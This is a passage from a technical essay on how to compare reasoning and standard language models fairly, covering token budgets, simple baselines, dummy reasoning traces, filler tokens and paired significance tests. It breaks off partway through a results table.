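As *k* grows, the weight moves towards very low values of τ. At *k* = 256 the average τ is 1/257, so pass@256 mostly shows whether a model is right about once in several hundred attempts.

Comparing one model's best of several answers with another model's single answer can easily mislead. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested four standard and five thinking models on eight tasks. They compared the weakest model's best of five answers with the strongest model's average score on a single answer. On GPQA the gap was only 3.5 points (74.2% for GPT-4o and 77.7% for o3-mini). They took this as a sign that a model trained to pick its best answer could come close to the best thinking model. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses include the right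 one 76% of the time. GPT-4o scored below that, so the small gap is no evidence that it can nearly match o3-mini.

The study's results on the travelling salesman problem, where a model must find the shortest route through a set of points, are more convincing. There are many possible routes, and a program can pick the shortest valid one from the model's answers without knowing the solution. On easy problems, GPT-4o's best-of-*n* accuracy rose from 42% to 95% as the number of calls grew, nearly matching o1's. On hard problems, even 256 calls brought no significant improvement. More computation could therefore make up for the lack of thinking only on the easy problems.

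The comparison did not match the number of tokens, however. The standard models could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, while the thinking models with a stated limit could write up to 32,768 or 65,536. Over 256 calls, GPT-4o could still write about a million tokens in total.

### Skipping the trace and sampling more

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) used short answers to test whether a thinking model needs its trace. They made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B skip thinking by starting its reply with a thinking block that contained only a statement that the thinking was finished. The model then wrote a worked solution as usual.

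With no limit on length, skipping the trace used between a fifth and a half as many tokens as thinking. On two theorem-proving tests, it did about as well as thinking from the first attempt. On the other five tests, it did worse at first but caught up by the largest *k* (16 or 64).

Ma and colleagues then compared the model with and without thinking at similar token counts. When a reply reached the token limit, they closed the thinking block and made the model give its final answer. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a school contest easier than AIME, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. With about 3,500 tokens, thinking scored higher on a single attempt but lower with two or more attempts (*k* ≥ 2).

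The lead at large *k* shrinks when the model must give a single answer. The table compares pass@*k* with majority voting over the same answers.

| Test | Token limit | Pass@*k*, thinking | Pass@*k*, skipped | Vote, thinking | Vote, skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | 73.3% | 77.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | 40.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
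| OlympiadBench | 3,000 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.1% | 55.5% |

On AIME 2025, a 14-point lead shrinks to 3 points, which is one problem out of 30. On OlympiadBench, a larger set of hard mathematics problems, the lead reverses.

Theorem proving is different because the proof checker Lean acts as a perfect verifier, so users can get the pass@*k* score in practice. On the MiniF2F test, several attempts per theorem without thinking proved 36.4% of the theorems using about 190,000 tokens in total, while one attempt per theorem with full thinking proved 34.8% using about 744,000. This is good evidence that the long traces were a poor use of computation on that test.

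Ma and colleagues also report that a model scored higher on OlympiadBench when it skipped the thinking trace than with full thinking, 55.8% to 54.1%, with one ninth of the latency. But the score without the trace came from selecting among many answers, and the full-thinking score came from a single answer. When voting was also used with thinking, with each answer limited to 3,000 tokens, the score was 59.1%, higher than both.

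The token matching has a weakness too. Ma and colleagues measured the average length of the answers without thinking and cut off the thinking replies slightly below it, so only the answers without thinking could run past the average on a hard question. The prompts also differed. One asked the model to think carefully step by step, and the other asked for a direct answer. The model may also have kept reasoning in its answers. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that thinking models frequently do this.

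Qwen's standard 32B model did much worse on AIME and coding problems than the reasoning model did with or without its trace, so these results don't favor standard models. Training to reason seems to have helped on those tests even when the model skipped its trace, although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Repeated sampling can also test the training claim. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR with up to 1,024 attempts per question. If training teaches a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts the base model gets. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 2,000 of the problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics problems.

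| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | Pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training more than quadrupled accuracy on the training problems, but with 256 attempts the base model was ahead. On AIME 2024, the same base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a version that other researchers had trained with RLVR solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find solutions more reliably but adds no new ones and loses some. This doesn't apply to models that learn from a stronger model's traces, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which stayed well above its base model at every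 *k*.

Yue and colleagues' table does not fully support their claim that base models overtake trained ones on all benchmarks. After 150 steps, the trained model still leads by a point on MATH-500 at *k* = 256, and three of the five other training methods match or slightly beat the base model on new Omni-MATH problems. The drop after long training is clearer, at 5 points on the Omni-MATH problems.

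The base model had no worked examples in its prompt, so its pass@1 may be low for the reasons Chandak and colleagues gave. This affects the gain at *k* = 1 more than the result at large *k*, because the model will usually use a suitable format at least once in 256 attempts.

The main objection is that the base model may be guessing. Yue and colleagues checked by reading its correct answers to the GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. At least one answer had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 of these problems, and for 5 of 6 problems on AIME 2024. They found the same pattern on coding problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also checked a sample by hand and found that valid reasoning supported most correct answers, particularly at larger *k*.

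*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and used a small thinking model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a 32B model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024. The judge was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so it may favour reasoning written in a similar style, although Wen and colleagues confirmed its reliability with manual checks. Yue and colleagues' readers had no such bias but checked only a few dozen problems. The two groups also studied different models, so both results could be right.

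*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how often the base model solves them, and attributes the losses mainly to those it solves only rarely. With a limited number of attempts in training, the model may never produce the rare correct approach, and it settles on a more common wrong one. Problems that the base model never solves contribute little to the losses, because it had almost no ability on them to lose. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training problems follow a planned order, or curriculum. Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as a result about particular training recipes, not a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

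For most users the gain at *k* = 1 matters more, because they ask once and can't check 256 answers. Dragoi and colleagues also found a gain in reliability. On five kinds of problem that went beyond the training examples, GRPO training raised the share of questions their model solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%.

### A curve instead of a point

Nie and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 show how much the outcome of a comparison can depend on the budget. The token counts in the voting rows include all five answers.

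| Setting | Limit per answer | Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 2,048 | 585 | 68.4% |
| Thinking on | 2,048 | 1,706 | 54.8% |
| Thinking off | 4,096 | 684 | 68.6% |
| Thinking on | 4,096 | 2,567 | 71.0% |
| Thinking off, vote of five | 512 | 1,970 | 57.0% |
| Thinking off, vote of five | 1,024 | 2,685 | 76.6% |

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, thinking scores 14 points lower than the non-reasoning baseline, and with 4,096 it scores 2 points higher. If the baseline can use about the same number of tokens to vote among five answers, thinking scores 6 points lower. Voting can also be a poor use of tokens. A vote among five answers of up to 512 tokens each did worse than a single answer with a limit of 2,048, because the 512-token limit cut off many of the answers too.

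The Qwen team, which allowed much longer outputs, measured 97.4% with thinking and 87.4% without on the same test. Thinking therefore has a clear lead when its traces have room to finish. But Nie and colleagues' score without thinking, 68.6%, is also 19 points below the Qwen team's. The token limit can't explain that gap, because the answers averaged 684 tokens out of an allowed 4,096. A difference in prompts, sampling or scoring probably lowered Nie and colleagues' baseline, and any such fault would affect every point on a curve.

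Thinking models can also divide their tokens among several answers. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B 24,000 thinking tokens per AIME 2024 problem. One long trace scored 66.7%, and a vote over three traces of 8,000 scored 63.3%. Three traces of 6,000, with a fourth call to combine the answers, scored 80.0%. On AIME 2025 the same three methods scored 60.0%, 60.0% and 73.3%. Combining beat the single long trace by only four problems on each exam, and a single trace of 20,000 tokens had scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The researchers also treated the budgets as minimums, inserting the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop early.

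A fair comparison should therefore run both sides at several token limits, up to the point where almost no answers are cut off. The horizontal axis should show the tokens each side used, because a model may leave most of a larger budget unused, as the models in ReasonLab did. The standard side needs a second curve for majority voting, and so does the thinking side if the claim is about the best use of a budget. Apple's researchers drew equal-budget curves of this kind for puzzles. Each point should include the share of answers that hit the limit, so readers can tell whether a low score reflects poor reasoning or a limit that was too low.

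Which part of the curves matters depends on the claim. A developer limited to 500 tokens per answer should compare the two sides at 500 tokens. A researcher who wants to know whether thinking uses computation better should compare them in the range where the thinking traces finish and the non-reasoning baseline has used as many tokens on voting.

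## Adding simpler baselines and dummy reasoning

A thinking model can beat a standard model at equal computation even if the test doesn't require reasoning, or if the content of the reasoning trace doesn't cause the improvement. Researchers check the first possibility with baselines much simpler than a language model, such as guessing or a conventional program. They check the second with *dummy reasoning*, which replaces the model's own trace with filler, shuffled text or a trace from another question.

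### Chance and the most common answer

Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options and 10% on questions with ten, so the same score can mean different things on different tests. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, put two such tests on a common scale with

$$\frac{kA - 1}{k - 1}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy and $k$ the number of options. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. An accuracy of 55% becomes 0.40 with four options and 0.50 with ten.

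If some answers are more common than others, always giving the most common one is a stronger baseline than guessing at random. When 80 of 100 film reviews are positive, a program that always answers "positive" scores 80%, so a score of 82% is weak evidence that a thinking model can classify reviews.

This baseline is missing from *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), a test on which a standard model did much better than thinking models. Its 150 prompts look complicated but need only a short reply, usually a refusal. One describes a lakeside concert, with some arithmetic about its location and tempo, and then asks for the colour of the stage curtains, which it never mentions. GPT-4o answered correctly in 300 tokens, while a distilled 14B model wrote more than 27,000 and repeated one passage 120 times. The table shows overall accuracy within 1,000 tokens, calculated from the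 scores for the five categories.

| Model | Prompt alone | With instructions on when not to answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (standard) | 59% | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 40% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 49% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1% | 3% |

The token limit probably explains most of the scores near zero. With the instructions and no limit, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both beat GPT-4o on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41% is harder to explain this way, since it averaged more than 2,000 tokens. But none of these models has a same-weights counterpart in the study. The closest substitute is the comparison between effort levels in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. The 120B version scored 41% at high effort and 39% at low, and the 20B version scored 28% at high and 30% at low. More thinking barely changed their scores, which is evidence against the claim that overthinking causes the errors, although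 the models still think at low effort.

The choice of prompts also favoured GPT-4o. Bamgbose and colleagues designed their first prompts to trigger wrong or excessive reasoning in advanced models, then used GPT-4o to write similar ones. A program that always replied that the question can't be answered would probably pass the unanswerable questions and the flawed mathematics problems, which together make up half of the test. It might also pass the 25 prompts about invented documents, for a total of 67%. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can recognise a bad question. To show that, the test would also need ordinary, answerable questions.

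### Showing only the answer options

The options in a multiple-choice test can give away the answer. To measure this, researchers hide the question and ask the model to choose from the options alone. If the model scores well above chance, some of its score on the full test may come from clues in the options.

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models this way. Every thinking model did better than every standard model, and the best, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above chance. They also measured how much the options help when the model can see the question. If a model scores $A_{\text{free}}$ without options and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, adding $k$ options should raise its score to $A_{\text{free}} + (1 - A_{\text{free}})/k$. They call any accuracy beyond that "exploitation":

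$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right)$$

A model that scores 60% without options should reach 70% with four. If it scores 85%, $E$ is 15 points.

Thinking models generally had higher values of $E$, but some of the difference may come from the scoring. The program that marked the free answers rejected numbers with too many significant figures unless they matched the expected answer exactly. These rejections lower $A_{\text{free}}$ and raise $E$. The prompt labeled in the paper as the one for questions with options also includes an instruction to write a single letter. If the label is right, that instruction could have kept standard models from reasoning while thinking models still wrote their traces.

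Raman and colleagues' two groups also consisted of different models. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) instead compared each of 12 models with and without reasoning on three tests, for 36 comparisons. It used a step-by-step prompt for models without a thinking switch, and set GPT-5's effort to "none", which that model doesn't support. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 comparisons when the model saw the full question, but in only 15 when it saw just the options. Reasoning therefore helps models exploit options in some cases, but the large gap between Raman and colleagues' groups probably comes partly from other differences between the models.

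A model that does well without the question may be inferring what was asked rather than using a shallow trick. GPT-5 scored 55.7% from the options alone on ARC, a test of school science. Balepur and colleagues read the traces of three other models and found that they often tried to work out the missing question. When the model guessed a question and then picked the right answer, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong answer. In other traces, the models relied on superficial cues. In a question about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other options were kitchen items. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it no longer answered correctly.

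In a paired comparison, it is useful to measure how much thinking adds to the score when the model sees the question and when it sees only the answer options. If thinking adds 10 points with the question and 9 without it, most of the gain could come from analysing the options. On Super GPQA, a graduate-level test, GPT-5 Mini and two other models scored about the same with and without the question when they didn't reason. Reasoning widened the difference between the two scores, which is good evidence that it helped the models use the question.

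Another control replaces the correct option with "none of the above" on some questions. When Raman and colleagues did this with the questions hidden, the thinking models' lead over standard models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. But the thinking models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time, though it was right only 25% of the time, so part of the drop may come from treating that option as a sign of a trick question. It is cleaner to have the model answer before showing it the options. This works only if the model can't reason again once it sees them, so a thinking model needs a setting that turns reasoning off.

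### A small trained classifier

A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign inputs to categories, can be far simpler than a language model. Raman and colleagues cite work by Turner and Kurzeja in which a decision tree, a short series of yes/no checks, scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without reading the questions. Wang and colleagues' hybrid model scored well below that with thinking on or off. The two studies may have used different versions of the test, but if a few checks on the answer options can beat both settings, the 5-point gap between thinking on and off is weak evidence of better reasoning.

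This baseline suits sentiment analysis, which means judging the feeling a text expresses. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, tested 504 configurations of models, tests and numbers of worked examples. They report that reasoning lowers F1 scores by up to 19.9 points on simple positive/negative classification and raises them by up to 16.0 on a 27-emotion test. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds.

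DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on film reviews without worked examples (78.0 against 97.9), but this gap is a poor guide to the effect of thinking. With examples, both models scored 99.3, so R1 probably had no trouble understanding the reviews. A problem with the required answer format is a more likely cause of its lower score.

The next table separates the five sibling pairs from the seven models that Huang and Wang ran with thinking on and off. It gives the average change in F1, calculated from their results. "Best" means the number of examples at which each model did best.

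| Test | Siblings, no examples | Siblings, best | On/off, no examples | On/off, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | −5.9 | −1.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Product reviews, 5 classes | −7.6 | −5.2 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Emotions, 27 classes | −2.2 | +2.0 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Switching thinking on made almost no difference on film reviews, so the claim that reasoning harms simple classification rests mainly on comparing sibling models with different training. The gain on emotion classification is better supported, since thinking helped in 12 of 14 on/off comparisons. It also fits an older review of more than 100 papers, *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which found that prompting models to reason step by step helps mainly with mathematics and logic.

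Huang and Wang didn't include a trained classifier, although their tests come with labelled training data. A classifier would have been particularly useful on the emotions test, where no model scored above 47.0. If one trained on thousands of examples did no better, the labels might be the problem, because people may not agree whether a comment expresses sadness or disappointment.

### A conventional algorithm

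Some tests consist of problems that an ordinary program can solve, such as the puzzles in Apple's study. Running such a program shows what score is achievable and how much computation that takes. It can also expose errors in the test. If the software used to score the models marks any of the program's correct answers wrong, the software has a bug.

*LLMTHINKBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 tasks, including sorting and adding lists of numbers. Microsoft's standard model Phi-4 scored 78.9% with 378 tokens per answer, while a related model trained to reason scored 69.5% with about 6,780. Phi-4 is clearly the better choice of the two here, but a few lines of code would solve every task exactly, so neither model is a sensible choice.

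The best-known comparison of this kind is in planning. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview within a week of its release, using PlanBench, their own set of planning problems. In its Blocksworld problems, a model has to find a sequence of moves that rearranges three to five blocks into a given pattern. The "Mystery" version disguises the names of the objects and actions, and a third version replaces them with random strings. The researchers also ran Fast Downward, a classical planner that searches systematically for a valid sequence of actions. The results below are from prompts without worked examples.

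| System | Blocksworld | Mystery | Random strings | Seconds per problem | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | – | – | $0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% | – | – | $0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | – | – | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | – | 11–36 | $3.69 |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% | 40–111 | $42.12 |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.27 | Almost nothing |

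Compared only with standard models, o1-preview looks like a breakthrough. The planner puts that in perspective, because it solved every problem at least 150 times faster. It also helps to explain o1-preview's drop on the disguised problems. Changing the names makes no difference to the planner, so the problems themselves were no harder, and o1-preview must have relied partly on familiar words. (The version with random strings also used a more formal prompt, which may have contributed.)

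The planner also offers guarantees that o1-preview lacks. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible to solve, o1-preview recognised only 27 as impossible and produced a full but invalid plan for 54. On 110 larger problems that required at least 20 steps, its accuracy fell to 23.6%.

A planner needs a formal description of the problem, which users may not have. A standard model can often write that description, or propose plans until a separate program finds one that works. Valmeekam and colleagues cite earlier work in which proposing and checking plans this way solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems. Their follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), argues that such a system can sometimes match o1 for much less money. A standard model with a checker is therefore a better baseline for a product claim than a standard model alone.

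Thinking models have since caught up with planners on much harder problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, and 205 for GPT-5. With random names, Gemini still solved 231 and GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini's traces show that it still recognised four of the domains, but it solved only 7 fewer tasks in the other four, so recognition doesn't explain its success.

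Each planner ran on a single processor core for up to 30 minutes per task, while the language models needed clusters of specialised chips. With equal computation, the planners might well still win. The standard model GPT-4.1 solved only 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205, an improvement that Corrêa and colleagues say is probably due to training for reasoning. That is plausible, but GPT-5 is also a newer model, and they didn't run any model with thinking off.

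### Altering the reasoning trace

If a task passes these checks and thinking still improves the score, the trace could be helping because of its content or because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. Researchers can separate these explanations by altering the trace and making the model answer from the altered version.

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues did this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), using three Qwen3 and two GPT-OSS models on questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question. They saved a model's trace for each question, then put all or part of it, or a dummy of the same length, into the thinking block, closed the block and read off the most probable answer letter. The last column gives the range of changes in accuracy compared with an empty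 block, in percentage points.

| Text in the thinking block | What it preserves | What it would mean if accuracy stayed high | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full trace | Everything | – | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The first part of the trace | The early steps | The later steps aren't needed | Mostly rises as the part gets longer |
| The trace's tokens in random order | Vocabulary and length | The words are enough without the argument | +0.3 to +10.8 |
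| Another question's trace | Fluent reasoning and length | The style of reasoning is enough | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | Length | Extra computation is enough | −3.9 to +4.2 |

None of the dummies came close to matching the full trace's benefit, so for these models and tests most of that benefit depends on content specific to the question. Shuffled traces kept some of the benefit, perhaps because a list of relevant terms or a frequently repeated answer is a useful hint.

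The truncation results need careful interpretation because accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, where a model tends to state its conclusion. Some of that late gain may come from the model copying an answer it has already written. Researchers could test this by deleting statements of the answer from the trace. Formatting caused a further problem for Qwen3-8B, which put a box command in 27% of its traces. The command biased the model towards answering "A", and its accuracy dropped when it received the last tenth of the trace.

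These results also don't show that the trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens play an important part in producing the answer but don't faithfully explain the computation behind it.

### When filler helps

Meaningless filler sometimes improves answers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler can match written reasoning on certain tasks, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common tests. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* found that newer models do gain. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer without reasoning, filler such as counting up from 1 raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%.

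The position of the filler matters. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested standard models on adding two numbers that they first had to recall as facts. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, another open model, from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the idea that the model uses the extra tokens for computation, since it can't work on a question it hasn't seen.

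The type of filler also matters. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a standard Qwen3 model solved 90.6% of multiplication problems without filler. Using Fibonacci numbers as filler raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but lists of animals or colours reduced it to almost zero, apparently because the model stopped following the short answer format. Filler helped less than ordinary written reasoning.

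Finding no gain from one kind of filler doesn't show that extra computation is useless. It is better to try several kinds, check that the answers keep the right format, and use the highest-scoring kind as a baseline. If an empty thinking block scores 45%, filler 51% and the real trace 80%, then 6 points of the trace's 35-point gain don't require meaningful reasoning.

### Are altered traces too strange to be a fair test?

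A model's thinking block doesn't normally contain random tokens or another question's reasoning. If accuracy drops when it does, the cause could be the unusual input rather than the loss of useful content. This objection doesn't apply when a dummy preserves the gain, because the gain evidently didn't depend on the original content.

Ballon and colleagues' results partly answer the objection. Random tokens were the strangest of their dummies, but accuracy stayed close to what it was with an empty block, so the tokens didn't badly confuse the models. A trace from another question looks more natural but lowered accuracy by as much as 18.4 points, probably because it misled the model. The benefit of a trace should therefore be measured against an empty block or harmless filler, because comparing it with a misleading trace would count the damage done by the dummy as a benefit of the original.

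Forcing a model to answer immediately is also unnatural. Ballon and colleagues gave models the first fifth of another, usually weaker, model's reasoning trace on GPQA questions that the other model had got wrong at that point. The models were right 21–34% of the time when they had to answer at once and 43–68% of the time when they could continue reasoning first. So a test that cuts thinking short can make a model look more dependent on the supplied text than it would be in normal use.

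Researchers can make dummy reasoning familiar to a model by including it in the worked examples, as *Reading Between the Dots* did, or in the training. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did the latter in *Beyond Semantics*, training small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct path. One model also learned from step-by-step records of A*, a standard search algorithm, solving each maze. On new mazes of the same kind, it found a valid path 79.9% of the time. A second model, trained with the same records attached to the wrong mazes, found one 83.3% of the time, and a third, trained only on the solutions, did so 10.0% of the time.

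The model with mismatched records did slightly better than the one with correct records, even though none of its traces was a valid search of the maze it was solving. With a different type of maze, its lead was much larger (89.1% vs. 56.2%). Reinforcement learning then raised the scores of the two models for the first maze type to 99.5% with mismatched records and 89.6% with correct ones. Irrelevant traces were normal for the model with mismatched records, so the objection about strange input doesn't apply to it.

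The mismatched records still showed how coordinates and searches work in mazes, and they gave the model much more text to learn from than the solutions alone. Some of the improvement over 10.0% could come from this extra training material. Training a model with equally long rows of dots would help separate the effect of the records' content from the effect of their length.

*Beyond Semantics* and Ballon and colleagues' study test different claims, so their results are compatible. The maze experiment in *Beyond Semantics* shows that training can produce a model that solves problems without a meaningful trace. Ballon and colleagues tested existing thinking models, which had learned to write traces about the question, and found that they depend on that content. *Beyond Semantics* also reports largely consistent results after further training of Qwen3-8B, a model that could already reason in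 ordinary language. That makes the maze result less likely to be specific to tiny models, but a thinking model that hasn't had this training may still need its trace.

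## Counting the difference question by question

Even a fair test can produce a gap by chance. Suppose a thinking model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%) and its standard counterpart answers 380 (76%). Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions as a sample from a much larger pool and calculates how much the gap could vary between samples.

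### One gap, two sets of answers

A reader who knows only the two averages has to treat them as independent, as if each model had answered its own 500 questions. The standard error, which measures how much the gap typically varies by chance, is then

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{500} + \frac{0.1824}{500}} = 0.026$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. Here the gap is 4 points, plus or minus 5.1. The interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no difference.

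But both models answered the same questions, so a researcher can pair the results. If the thinking model alone is right on $b$ questions and the standard model alone on $c$, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}$$

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If neither model is better, each of these $b+c$ questions is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

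$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The *p*-value, calculated from this statistic, is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, which requires a statistic above 3.84.

The table shows two sets of answers that both produce scores of 80% and 76%.

| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
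|---|---|---|
| Both right | 365 | 290 |
| Only the thinking model right | 35 | 110 |
| Only the standard model right | 15 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 85 | 10 |
| Unpaired interval | 4 ± 5.1 points | 4 ± 5.1 points |
| Paired interval | 4 ± 2.8 points | 4 ± 5.5 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 8 | 2 |
| *p* | 0.005 | 0.16 |

Only the first set is good evidence that the thinking model is better. Readers can't distinguish the two sets by their averages alone, so a study should also publish $b$ and $c$.

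Pairing usually helps because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when we subtract. It doesn't help in the second set, where the models disagree on 200 questions. Two models with these scores would disagree on only about 172 if their errors were independent, so the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one, which is unusual. Kotawala (2026) found in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that, for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, an unpaired comparison needs a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

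### Small tests

These formulas rely on a normal approximation, which is poor for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and found that, with 100 questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Intervals for paired differences were also too narrow on small tests.

The problem is easiest to see when a model gets everything right. In *SyntaxBench*, with thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B counted the letters correctly in all 200 English words, and the published interval runs from 100% to 100%. It came from a bootstrap, which resamples the results and so can't produce a wrong answer when they contain none. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 98% to 100%. For differences between two models, they recommend Bayesian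 intervals. Their criticism doesn't apply to Miller's method on tests with thousands of questions.

For McNemar's test the remedy is to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=\max(b,c)}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{i}\Big/\,2^{\,b+c} \qquad (b \neq c)$$

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where one method alone solves 8 and the other alone solves 1. The exact *p* is 0.039, about twice the approximate value of 0.020.

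One year's AIME has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. In the exact test, a 5–0 split gives a *p* of 0.0625, so significance on a single run requires at least a 6–0 split. A lead smaller than 20 points on one run therefore cannot be significant.

### Repeated runs

Averaging over several runs reduces the noise from drawing tokens at random, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's notation, with $K$ answers per question from each model,

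$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are how much each model's score varies when it answers the same question again. The researcher should first average each model's scores on each question, then calculate the standard error from the $n$ differences between those averages. Treating ten runs of 500 questions as 5,000 separate questions would make the interval much too narrow.

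Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the gap needed for significance on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. An unpaired comparison needs about 11 points, a paired one about 8, and a paired one averaged over many runs only 2 to 4. Lowering the temperature also makes answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test.

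### How far scores move

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this noise on nine small thinking models. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. Changing the temperature could also move average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens from the draw, could move them by up to 8. Running one model on different computer clusters moved its score by up to 8 points, even with several seeds.

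Switching evaluation software left one model at 26.6% and lowered another from 22.2% to 17.7%. But each score came from only three runs of 30 questions, so chance alone could explain the drop. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running at least ten seeds for tests of this size and tuning the sampling settings separately for each model.

They then retested published models under one setup. The table shows some of the results, with the standard deviation across ten runs for AIME.

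| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
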